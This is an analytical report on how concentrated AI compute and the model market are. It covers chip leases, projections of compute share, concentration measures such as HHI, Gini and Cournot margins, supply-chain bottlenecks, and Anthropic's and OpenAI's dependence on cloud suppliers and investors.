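Some leases give the tenant much firmer control. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The legal owner has no AI business of its own. Anthropic can rely on keeping the chips as long as it pays. If it stops paying, Broadcom, which guarantees most of the debt, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. An ownership table would therefore list these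 chips under a company that has almost no say in how they are used.

Anthropic is trying to get more capacity on such terms. In the first half of 2026 it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. Some of these leases are part of a programme, Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated buildings that other firms run for it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's aim is to depend less on cloud suppliers, which might "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has also written software that moves work between different suppliers' chips, which makes losing any one supplier less damaging but can't replace the lost capacity.

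A developer has even less control when a cloud company runs its model for the cloud company's own customers. The developer may earn money from those chips without being able to switch them to research. Whether this capacity is counted can change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10–25%. Epoch AI includes it for Anthropic, which pays for the chips and records all the revenue, but not for OpenAI, which at the time did neither.

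Owners may also be unable to use their computing capacity well. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX rented out the site after running into slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link it to its other data centres. SpaceX had the legal right to train its own models there, but could not do so well enough to make that the best use of the site.

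### If two developers outgrow the rest of the world

Epoch AI has illustrated how quickly compute could become concentrated. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's running compute, slightly more than the estimates above imply. Their capacity quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, and after t years it is

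s(t) = 0.20 × (4/3)ᵗ.

The share doubles when (4/3)ᵗ = 2, so t = ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. It reaches 84% after five years and would pass an impossible 100% after 5.6 years. The calculation therefore limits how long the two companies could keep outgrowing everyone else at these rates, but it does not predict their eventual share. It is also very sensitive to the growth rates. If their capacity grew 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would take more than seven years to double.

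Recent spending is consistent with fast growth in compute, but it isn't enough to determine the rate, which also depends on prices. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. By May 2026, however, the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. At prices 30% higher, three times the money buys only 2.3 times as much compute, which is less than the growth Epoch AI assumes for the world as a whole. Long contracts signed at earlier prices protect developers from part of this increase, though Anthropic has also bought a lot of expensive short-term capacity.

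OpenAI and Anthropic's share could stop rising long before it reached 80%, for several reasons. Other firms have already reserved much of the existing capacity under long contracts, so the two companies would have to outbid them or wait. Chip production also has physical limits. In 2025 the bottlenecks were advanced packaging (joining a chip's parts together) and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also estimates that worldwide growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since.

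Once the two companies used most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling theirs only if the world's total supply quadrupled too. Epoch AI calculates that this would require capital expenditure on AI to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would have to exceed $8 trillion by 2030, close to 8% of the world's present output. The companies paying for most of the build-out have little spare cash for such an increase. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* noted in June that the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

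Borrowing could delay the problem. Epoch AI doubts that finance is the immediate limit, because Anthropic's partners raised nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. But lenders relied heavily on the credit of larger companies at this scale, with Broadcom or Google backing most of the debt. On the TPU purchase, lenders without Broadcom's guarantee charged 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion, partly because they would also be repaid last.

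### What compute leaves out

The H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed, but real work also depends on memory, software and the connections between chips. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, but it can be very inaccurate for running AI agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two developers with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore serve very different numbers of customers. The estimates also don't measure idle time, so a rented chip counts in full even if the developer leaves it unused.

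The same capacity can also cost different companies different amounts. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that an hour on Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less than an hour on a comparable Nvidia chip. Google also pays no profit margin to a cloud company, so DeepMind's compute may cost less than half of what OpenAI pays for the same number of H100-equivalents. This advantage comes from ownership and doesn't appear in figures for how much compute each company uses.

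More compute doesn't guarantee better models. At the end of 2025 Meta owned more compute than OpenAI used, but it was still trying to catch up and had spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of Scale AI, a data company. Skilled researchers can find training methods that get more from each chip, and competitors can often learn from methods that work. Chinese companies own very little of the world's compute, yet in October 2026 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched what the best closed models could do in cybersecurity six or seven months earlier. A large lead in chips seems to have produced a lead of months in cybersecurity, although Chinese developers can also rent capacity abroad.

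The division of compute between research and serving users also matters, because serving users brings in revenue and reaches people now, while research may make a developer more capable a year later. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, while Anthropic put most of its compute spending into research and training. Half of OpenAI's total is about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's very rough estimate for DeepMind's research is around a million, so DeepMind may well have used more compute for research even if OpenAI used more overall.

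## Concentration measures and what they do not show

Concentration measures combine the shares of everyone in a market into a single number. Regulators use them to judge mergers, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI. The calculations are easy, but the result depends mostly on two choices, which companies to include and what to count. For example, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could make it one of a handful of major companies or one user among thousands, depending on who else counts as part of the same market.

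### Four measures

Let s₁, s₂, … sₙ be the shares of n firms, from the largest to the smallest. The top-k share adds up the k largest:

Cₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

The combined share of the three largest firms is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how that total is divided among them. It is 75% whether the firms have 25% each or 65%, 5% and 5%.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) avoids this problem by squaring each share before adding:

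HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in per cent, the three equal leaders contribute 1,875 points to the HHI and the unequal ones 4,275. A monopoly scores 10,000. Small firms add little, since ten firms with 1% each contribute ten points in total. One can therefore estimate the HHI quite well without data on the smallest firms.

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Four firms with 25% each have an HHI of 2,500, so any market with that score has an effective number of four, however many firms it contains.

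The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the firms. With shares as fractions and the firms now numbered from the smallest to the largest, it is

G = [Σ (2i − n − 1) sᵢ] ÷ n

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all firms have equal shares and close to 1 when one of many firms has almost everything. Economists use it mainly for incomes, and it can mislead when applied to markets. Two firms that split a market equally have a Gini coefficient of 0, although customers have only two suppliers and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 5,000.

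### The same five developers in two markets

Epoch AI's median estimates of compute use at the end of 2025 show how much measured concentration depends on the choice of market. The table treats the five leading developers' compute first as the whole market and then as part of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared | Share of world total | Share squared |
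|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 28.4% | 806 | 10.9% | 118 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 25.8% | 664 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 16.3% | 266 | 6.3% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 10.1% | 102 | 3.9% | 15 |
| Total | 6.13 | 100% | 2,215 | 38.3% | 325 |

If the five companies are treated as the whole market, the HHI is about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 equal firms. If their shares are calculated from the world total instead, they contribute only about 325 points. Other users add to that, but if none of them runs more chips than OpenAI, the full HHI can't exceed about 970.

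The higher figure depends little on Epoch AI's estimates, because five firms score at least 2,000 however they divide the market. Counting only five developers therefore guarantees a score that indicates a concentrated market. Counting the owners of compute instead of its users gives a different result. Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute, Meta about 11.5%, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle about 35% between them. Even if those three own equal amounts, the five owners contribute nearly 1,170 points.

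The Gini coefficient for the five developers is just 0.18 because their shares are fairly similar. Adding 95 companies that use almost no compute raises it to 0.96 but barely changes the HHI. A high Gini coefficient may therefore mean only that the analyst has included many small firms.

The right market depends on the question. The five developers are the better group for assessing who can train the most capable models, although that group leaves out the Chinese developers. The world total is better for assessing who could outbid others for chips. Neither is a market in the competition-law sense, because customers buy access to models, not the compute behind them.

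### When US regulators object to a merger

The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* explains when the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger is illegal. They do so if the merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further they exceed the thresholds.

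When firms with shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the HHI of the five-developer market would rise by about 1,100 points to more than 3,300, far above the thresholds. Measured against the world total, the increase would be about 160 points, which is still more than 100, but the HHI would remain well below 1,800 and the merged company would have only 18% of the market. Regulators would presume harm in the narrow market but not in the broad one, even though the companies and their chips would be the same in both.

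The thresholds have also changed. From 1982 to 2010, regulators called a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In 2010 they raised the threshold for presuming harm to 2,500, with a minimum increase of 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and in 2023 they restored the older figures. The five-developer market would have been below the threshold in 2022 but is above it now. The law firm Vedder's *FTC and DOJ affirm commitment to Biden-era merger guidelines* reports that the agencies kept the 2023 rules under President Trump, partly for stability.

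These rules apply to mergers, so a company that reaches a large share by winning customers doesn't trigger them. An HHI above 1,800 is a reason to look closely at a proposed deal, but it doesn't establish that any company already in the market has too much power.

### Who leads in business spending

Spending on access to AI models is closer to a market that a regulator might recognise. The best-known estimates appear in *2026* (2026), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. According to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, the report uses a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies to estimate shares of business spending on models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software call a model directly. The estimated shares are 55% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google.

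Anthropic's share contributes 3,025 points. Adding the other two brings the HHI to 4,067, equivalent to about 2.5 firms of equal size. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, which gave an HHI of at least 2,770. If a regulator accepted API spending as a market, Anthropic would trigger the presumption of harm by buying even a rival with a 1% share, because the HHI would rise by 110.

Menlo has a financial interest in the result because it has invested in Anthropic through several funding rounds, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) points out. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another venture capital firm, reached a very different conclusion. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gave OpenAI about 56% of spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that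 a16z invests in OpenAI and that it surveyed 100 executives at large companies. The executives expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each.

Each investor's survey ranked first a company that the investor had backed. That should make readers cautious, but it doesn't prove bias, because the surveys covered different customers and different kinds of spending. Company accounts are a partial check. Even if both companies counted partner sales the same way, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been higher than OpenAI's, and much of OpenAI's comes from consumers. Anthropic therefore plausibly leads in business spending, though its exact share is much less certain.

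The ranking also changes with the product. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports which platform 162 companies mainly used to build and coordinate AI agents in August 2026. OpenAI's platform was the main one for 33% of them, Google's for 24% and Anthropic's for 11%. The survey counts every company equally, regardless of how much it spends. A company can also build its agents on OpenAI's platform and still pay for Anthropic's models.

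Google probably has a larger share of business customers than API spending suggests. Pejic explains that Google sells much of its AI as part of its cloud and office software, so the money never appears as separate spending on models. Other developers' products are easier to count because customers pay for them separately.

Shares of revenue also differ from shares of use. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic took in the most revenue despite handling fewer tokens, the fragments of text that developers use to measure and charge for use. In Menlo's figures, open models, which anyone can download and run, account for 19% of the tokens US businesses use but only 4% of their spending on models, because a million tokens cost an average of $0.13 on open models and $0.70 on closed ones.

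A large share of a small market may indicate very little power. Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, accounts for 61% of US business spending on open models and would contribute over 3,700 points to an HHI for that market. But Kimi accounts for only about 2.4% of those businesses' spending on all models.

### Concentration along the supply chain

AI developers depend on cloud companies, which depend on chipmakers, which need specialised machines and materials. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these layers using the HHI. He takes shares from official statistics, industry bodies and market research, with data as of July 2026, and grades each figure by how directly it measures concentration. Where a source reports small suppliers as one group, he leaves that group out of the sum of squares, so his scores are minimum values.

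| Layer | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models, by provider | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production, by country | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that models are the least concentrated layer and that public debate has focused on the wrong end of the chain. The evidence is strong for the most concentrated layers, advanced packaging and printing machines, and no plausible change of method would make either look competitive. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, and that share alone accounts for the 8,100 points. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the printing machines.

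Akimitsu's low HHI for models is much less reliable. It comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Chinese open models handled about 66% of that traffic, whereas in Menlo's survey open models from all countries took 4% of US business spending. The spending shares in Menlo's survey give an HHI more than three times as high, close to the one for high-bandwidth memory. Akimitsu calls the OpenRouter figure a proxy, but his claim that the model layer is competitive depends on it and on a count of model releases.

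That count gives very different scores depending on whether models are grouped by developer or by country. By developer, the HHI for leading models released in 2025 was around 490, the score that about 20 developers with equal shares would produce. By country, it was at least 4,040, because Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. Akimitsu reports an even higher country score of 5,539 for 2026, but only 23 models had appeared by July. The country score is more useful to a government worried about foreign control, and the developer score to a customer looking for a cheaper supplier.

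The HHI also doesn't show what a dominant supplier can do with its position. When an input's price rises, the cost of the finished product rises roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by about 0.1%. China, which produces 99% of the world's newly refined gallium, can therefore do little to AI developers by charging more. It could do much more harm by refusing to sell, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States.

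### Counting relationships

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) counts business relationships instead of measuring sales. The researchers began with 36 model developers and searched Google month by month for news of their partnerships, investments and other deals from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplied, funded or worked with whom. They checked 50 of the recorded relationships by hand and confirmed every detail of 45. One contained an error, and they could no longer check the sources for the other four.

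A company's "market share" in this study is its share of all relationships, with each relationship counted once for every month it appears. Among established relationships between companies, the HHI, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.054 for compute and hardware, 0.036 for models and 0.020 for the whole network. The corresponding effective numbers of companies are about 18, 28 and 51. The Gini coefficient for the whole network is 0.835, and the best-connected tenth of companies have 80% of the relationships.

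An HHI of 0.054 equals 540 on the scale that merger regulators use, which seems very low for a business in which one company packages nine-tenths of the most advanced chips. It is this low because a small software trial counts as much as a billion-dollar contract for processors. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by revenue would probably give higher concentration. Their HHI measures how widely business connections are spread, so it cannot meaningfully be compared with the threshold of 1,800.

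The finding that concentration has risen over time also needs qualification. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top tenth have both trended upwards since late 2023, so the network has become more unequal. But the effective number has also risen, which means that the HHI, the measure competition regulators use, has fallen, indicating less concentration. The number of companies grew sharply over the same period, and many of the newcomers have few connections. Adding them can raise the Gini coefficient without giving the leaders a larger share, as with the 95 small companies added to the five developers.

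### Downloads of open models

Concentration among developers of open models fell for several years. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) obtained the complete download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted no more than one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. They also repeated the analysis using only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, to exclude automated downloads of old models that nobody is really using.

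In 2021 the HHIs for developers and for countries were roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads until late 2022. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that hobbyists could adapt cheaply, brought in thousands of new contributors. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share from 20% to more than half, and the HHI fell steeply. It began to rise again in 2025 as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen gained users.

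Download concentration was low among models created in the year to August 2025. The ten most downloaded developers contributed only about 460 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The leader, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community group that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. In some of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues credit those downloads to the original developers, which changes the ranking. Both methods are reasonable, since one measures who distributes models and the other measures whose models people use.

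Downloads are a weak guide to economic power because they are free and the person downloading may never use the model. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, close to Menlo's figures for US businesses a year later. Concentration fell in a part of the industry that earns very little of the revenue. Free distribution could matter more for informational power, because an open model can reach people who never pay its developer.

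### From concentration to prices

Regulators care about concentration mainly because it may allow firms to raise prices. A model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838 makes the link precise. Each firm i chooses a quantity qᵢ to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given, and the price P depends on the total quantity Q. If each unit costs the firm cᵢ to supply, its profit is

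πᵢ = P(Q)qᵢ − cᵢqᵢ

The firm sells more until another unit would add nothing to its profit. An extra unit brings in the price P but slightly lowers the price of everything else the firm sells, so at the best quantity

P + P′(Q)qᵢ − cᵢ = 0

where P′(Q), a negative number, is the change in price caused by one more unit. Moving terms and dividing by P gives the firm's margin, which economists call the Lerner index:

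(P − cᵢ) ÷ P = −P′(Q)qᵢ ÷ P = sᵢ ÷ ε

Here sᵢ = qᵢ ÷ Q is the firm's share, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Weighting each firm's margin by its share and adding them up gives

average margin = Σ sᵢ(sᵢ ÷ ε) = HHI ÷ ε

with the HHI on its scale from 0 to 1. Menlo's shares give an HHI of 0.407, so with an elasticity of 2 the average margin would be about 20%. Anthropic's would be 27.5% and OpenAI's 15.5%, while a monopolist's would be 50%. The elasticity is only an assumption, and it matters a great deal. At 1.5 the average margin would be 27%, and at 4 it would be 10%.

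The Cournot model assumes that firms choose quantities, which suits AI developers better than most software companies because AI developers book chips long in advance and their capacity limits how many customers they can serve. But the Cournot model also treats their products as identical. If several developers had spare capacity and almost interchangeable AI models, price competition between just two of them could push margins close to zero. Collusion could keep margins high even in a market with many firms.

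A higher HHI can also accompany lower prices. Suppose two developers sell the same service, each unit costs them $40, and the price is $100 minus $1 for each unit they sell in total. In Cournot's model, each sells 20 units at $60, and the HHI is 5,000. If one developer then cuts its cost to $10, it sells 40 units and its rival sells 10. The HHI rises to 6,800 and the average margin rises from 33% to 68%, but the price falls to $50. If the two had merged instead, with costs still at $40, the price would have risen to $70.

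Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's version of this objection, that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. One therefore has to find out why a share grew. Anthropic's share rose while it cut some prices, which is consistent with better or cheaper products. Its tokens still cost more than its competitors', according to TechRadar. Customers may pay the difference because the models are better, or because they have built so much around the models that switching would be expensive. Market shares don't show which explanation is right, but evidence on how often and how easily customers switch could.

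A company can also lead a market while losing money. Anthropic had an operating loss in the quarter when Menlo put its share at 55%. This is consistent with Cournot's formula, which compares the price with the cost of one more unit. Suppose a developer charges $10 for work that costs $6 to run, and spends another $5 on research. Its Lerner index is 40%, but its operating loss is 10% of revenue. A developer with such a loss depends on investors or savings to keep going. Google has only 9% in Menlo's figures, but its parent, Alphabet, is highly profitable and could afford a price war for much longer.

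All these measures treat companies as independent rivals, although Alphabet owns part of Anthropic. Economists have adapted the HHI to allow for such shareholdings, but other forms of dependence may not show up in market shares. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country that used to trade with two partners and now relies on one. Its total trade may be unchanged, but the remaining partner can do it far more harm. An AI developer that moved all its work from three cloud companies to one would be in the same position, and its share of customers' spending would not change.

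## Dependence on suppliers, shareholders and rivals

Amazon rents computing capacity to Anthropic, sells Anthropic's Claude models to its own cloud customers, holds 14.6% of the company's shares and offers rival models called Nova. Google has the same four ties, with Gemini as the rival. Anthropic's size is therefore a poor measure of its power relative to either firm, because each could affect its costs, sales and funding at once. Anthropic warned investors that these overlapping roles create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

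### Chips and data centres

A company that supplies compute could raise its prices, deliver late or give scarce chips to its own AI lab. Anthropic's main protection is its contracts. The terms below come from Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its figures come from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which counts signed contracts at face value.

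| Developer | Supplier | Value ($ billions) | Period | How the developer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | at least 121.3 | 2026–2033 | only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at least 110.0 | 2026–2036 | only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least 44.9 | 2026–2033 | after such a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
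| Anthropic | SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2026–2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | about 300 | – | mostly undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 250 | – | mostly undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about 138 | – | mostly undisclosed |

Anthropic's contracts with the three cloud companies protect the suppliers' income at least as well as they protect Anthropic's supply. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. If Microsoft fails to deliver a block of capacity, Anthropic can cancel that block and avoid paying for it, but it doesn't get replacement chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out many of the prices in the agreements it published, so outsiders can't tell how firmly suppliers have fixed them.

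The SpaceX agreements, which include the lease of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, are much easier for either side to end. At full delivery, they will cost Anthropic almost as much each quarter as it spent on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Suppliers also have to consider the revenue they would lose by cutting off a developer. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) divides the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier by that supplier's revenue. The result is 63% for SpaceX and 39% for the chip designer Broadcom, but only 4.1% for Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. SpaceX therefore seems to have the strongest reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. But these percentages overstate what a supplier would lose during a chip shortage, because another developer might take the chips straight away. Google, for example, already rents chips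 from SpaceX.

Microsoft depends far more on OpenAI than on Anthropic. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and roughly as much as OpenAI itself took in. OpenAI accounts for around 70% of revenue in Microsoft's AI business, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Microsoft could hardly cut off OpenAI without damaging the part of its business that investors watch most closely.

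### Sales through a rival's cloud

Cloud companies also control some of AI developers' access to customers. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud company keeps a fee on each sale, and it could raise that fee or promote its own model over Anthropic's.

The cloud company can also see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Suppose a bank pays $10 million a year for Claude through a cloud account, and its contract ends in March. In February, the cloud company could offer the bank its own model for $8 million. This is a more realistic danger than copying Claude, because a list of prices doesn't explain how to train a model. Forlini notes that suppliers might also learn about Anthropic's operations and its need for compute, which would help them plan their own products.

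Anthropic can limit this power by selling directly and through all three clouds. A cloud company that made Claude hard to buy would lose its fee on Claude sales and perhaps the customer's other business. But the fee is a weak restraint on a cloud company whose own model is a good substitute, because the company keeps all the revenue from that model and only part of the revenue from Claude.

### Suppliers as lenders and shareholders

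Some suppliers also lend Anthropic money to buy what they sell. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes charge 9% interest a year, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to $1.56 billion after five years.

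Zinner describes two further sources of funding. Google offered up to $20 billion, which it can delay if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon offered up to $15 billion in stages that depend on computing capacity. The Google offer shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering, as it did in November. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, it can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, an option an ordinary bank would not have.

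After the November share sale, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%. Converting all its notes into shares would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but it can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%. Amazon could have waived that limit but chose not to.

None of these shares gives Amazon or Google a vote. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic.

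American Bazaar reported in October 2025 that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. OpenAI has since issued more shares. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated in March that Microsoft had 23%, the Japanese investor SoftBank 13%, Amazon 6% and Nvidia 4%. The estimate assumes that they all invest everything they have promised. Taylor, in *Built to benefit everyone*, writes that the Foundation controls the company despite its minority stake.

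A supplier's stake in a developer gives it only a limited reason not to harm the developer. If Amazon raised Anthropic's bill by $1 billion, it would collect the full amount, while its 14.6% share of Anthropic's loss would be only $146 million. The stake matters more when the damage to Anthropic is much larger than Amazon's gain, for instance if Amazon withheld chips that Anthropic urgently needed. Amazon would lose money overall once Anthropic's loss exceeded about seven times Amazon's gain. Counting the notes, whose value also depends on Anthropic's, lowers that multiple to about four.

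### Measuring dependence

The simplest measure of dependence is the share of an input that comes from one supplier. In AIStockWire's tally, Oracle accounts for about 41% of OpenAI's contracts and Microsoft for 34%. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is only 14% of its $895.4 billion total. OpenAI therefore looks much more dependent on a single supplier than Anthropic, although the tally includes amounts OpenAI may never spend.

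Long contracts can also hide where a developer is vulnerable now. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year over the terms of the contracts. Its payments to SpaceX will be about $37 billion a year at full delivery. For the next year or so, Anthropic's largest supplier may therefore be the one that can most easily stop supplying it.

The second measure is the cost of switching. If moving to an equally good supplier has a one-time cost of S, and the developer needs the capacity for another T years, the current supplier can charge up to S ÷ T more per year before the developer would save money by leaving. Suppose a developer pays $10 billion a year and will need the capacity for four more years. Rewriting software, moving data and leaving chips idle during the move would cost $2 billion. The supplier can charge up to an extra $500 million a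 year, or 5%.

Minimum payments make switching far more expensive. If Anthropic spent evenly under its ten-year contract with Amazon and left after four years, it would still owe about $66 billion. When chips are scarce, there may be no equally good supplier with spare capacity, so a calculation based on switching costs would understate the current supplier's power.

Network measures add dependence that passes through several companies. One that Abeltino and colleagues review is flow betweenness, which adds up how much traffic between other members of a network passes through company i:

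C(i) = Σ mⱼₖ(i)

Here mⱼₖ(i) is the part of the largest possible flow from j to k that goes through i, and the sum covers every pair of other companies. Suppose chipmakers can send a developer 100 units of compute, 50 through one cloud company, 30 through a second and 20 through a third. For that pair, the largest cloud company scores 50. But if one factory packages 90 of the 100 units, the factory scores 90. The developer then depends heavily on the factory's owner, with which it may have no contract, even though it has three cloud suppliers.

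Other network measures deal with votes. In the Shapley-Shubik index, shareholders join a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and each one's score is the fraction of orders in which it turns a minority into a majority. If OpenAI's shares in October 2025 had carried equal votes and each of the three groups had voted together, any two could have formed a majority. Each would have scored one-third, although their stakes ranged from 26% to 47%. At Anthropic, the co-founders' company scores 1 on general shareholder matters and everyone else scores 0. Amazon's score of 0 is correct as a measure of voting power, but Amazon can still influence Anthropic because it can delay a shipment of chips.

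### Adjusting the HHI for a stake

A stake in a rival can weaken competition even if it carries no votes. Suppose Google cuts its price and wins a customer from Anthropic. As a shareholder, Google bears part of Anthropic's loss, so it has less reason to cut the price. In 1986, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop proposed an adjustment to the HHI for such cases.

It follows from Cournot's model. A firm with share s₁ that owns a fraction b of a rival with share s₂ counts b of the rival's profit as its own. Its margin rises from s₁ ÷ ε to (s₁ + bs₂) ÷ ε, where ε is again the elasticity of demand. Averaging the margins across the market as before gives

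adjusted HHI = HHI + b × s₁ × s₂

Menlo puts Google's market share at 9% and Anthropic's at 55%. On those figures, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic adds 0.134 × 9 × 55, or about 66 points, to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration, raising it from 4,067 to 4,133. A full merger would add 990 points.

The increase is small mainly because Google's share is small. Google's own incentives change much more. With an elasticity of 2 and unchanged market shares, its margin would rise from 4.5% to 8.2%.

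The formula applies only to a passive stake. If Google could also set Anthropic's prices, it would raise them to send customers to Gemini, because it would bear only 13.4% of Anthropic's losses. The addition would then be (b + 1/b) × s₁ × s₂, or about 3,760 points, nearly four times that of a full merger. Keeping Google's shares non-voting therefore matters a great deal for competition. The formula also leaves out Google's role as a supplier, so it doesn't capture whether Google might use its chips to send customers to Gemini.

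### What competition authorities found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff reported that the cloud companies had obtained rights to shares or revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information, but they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

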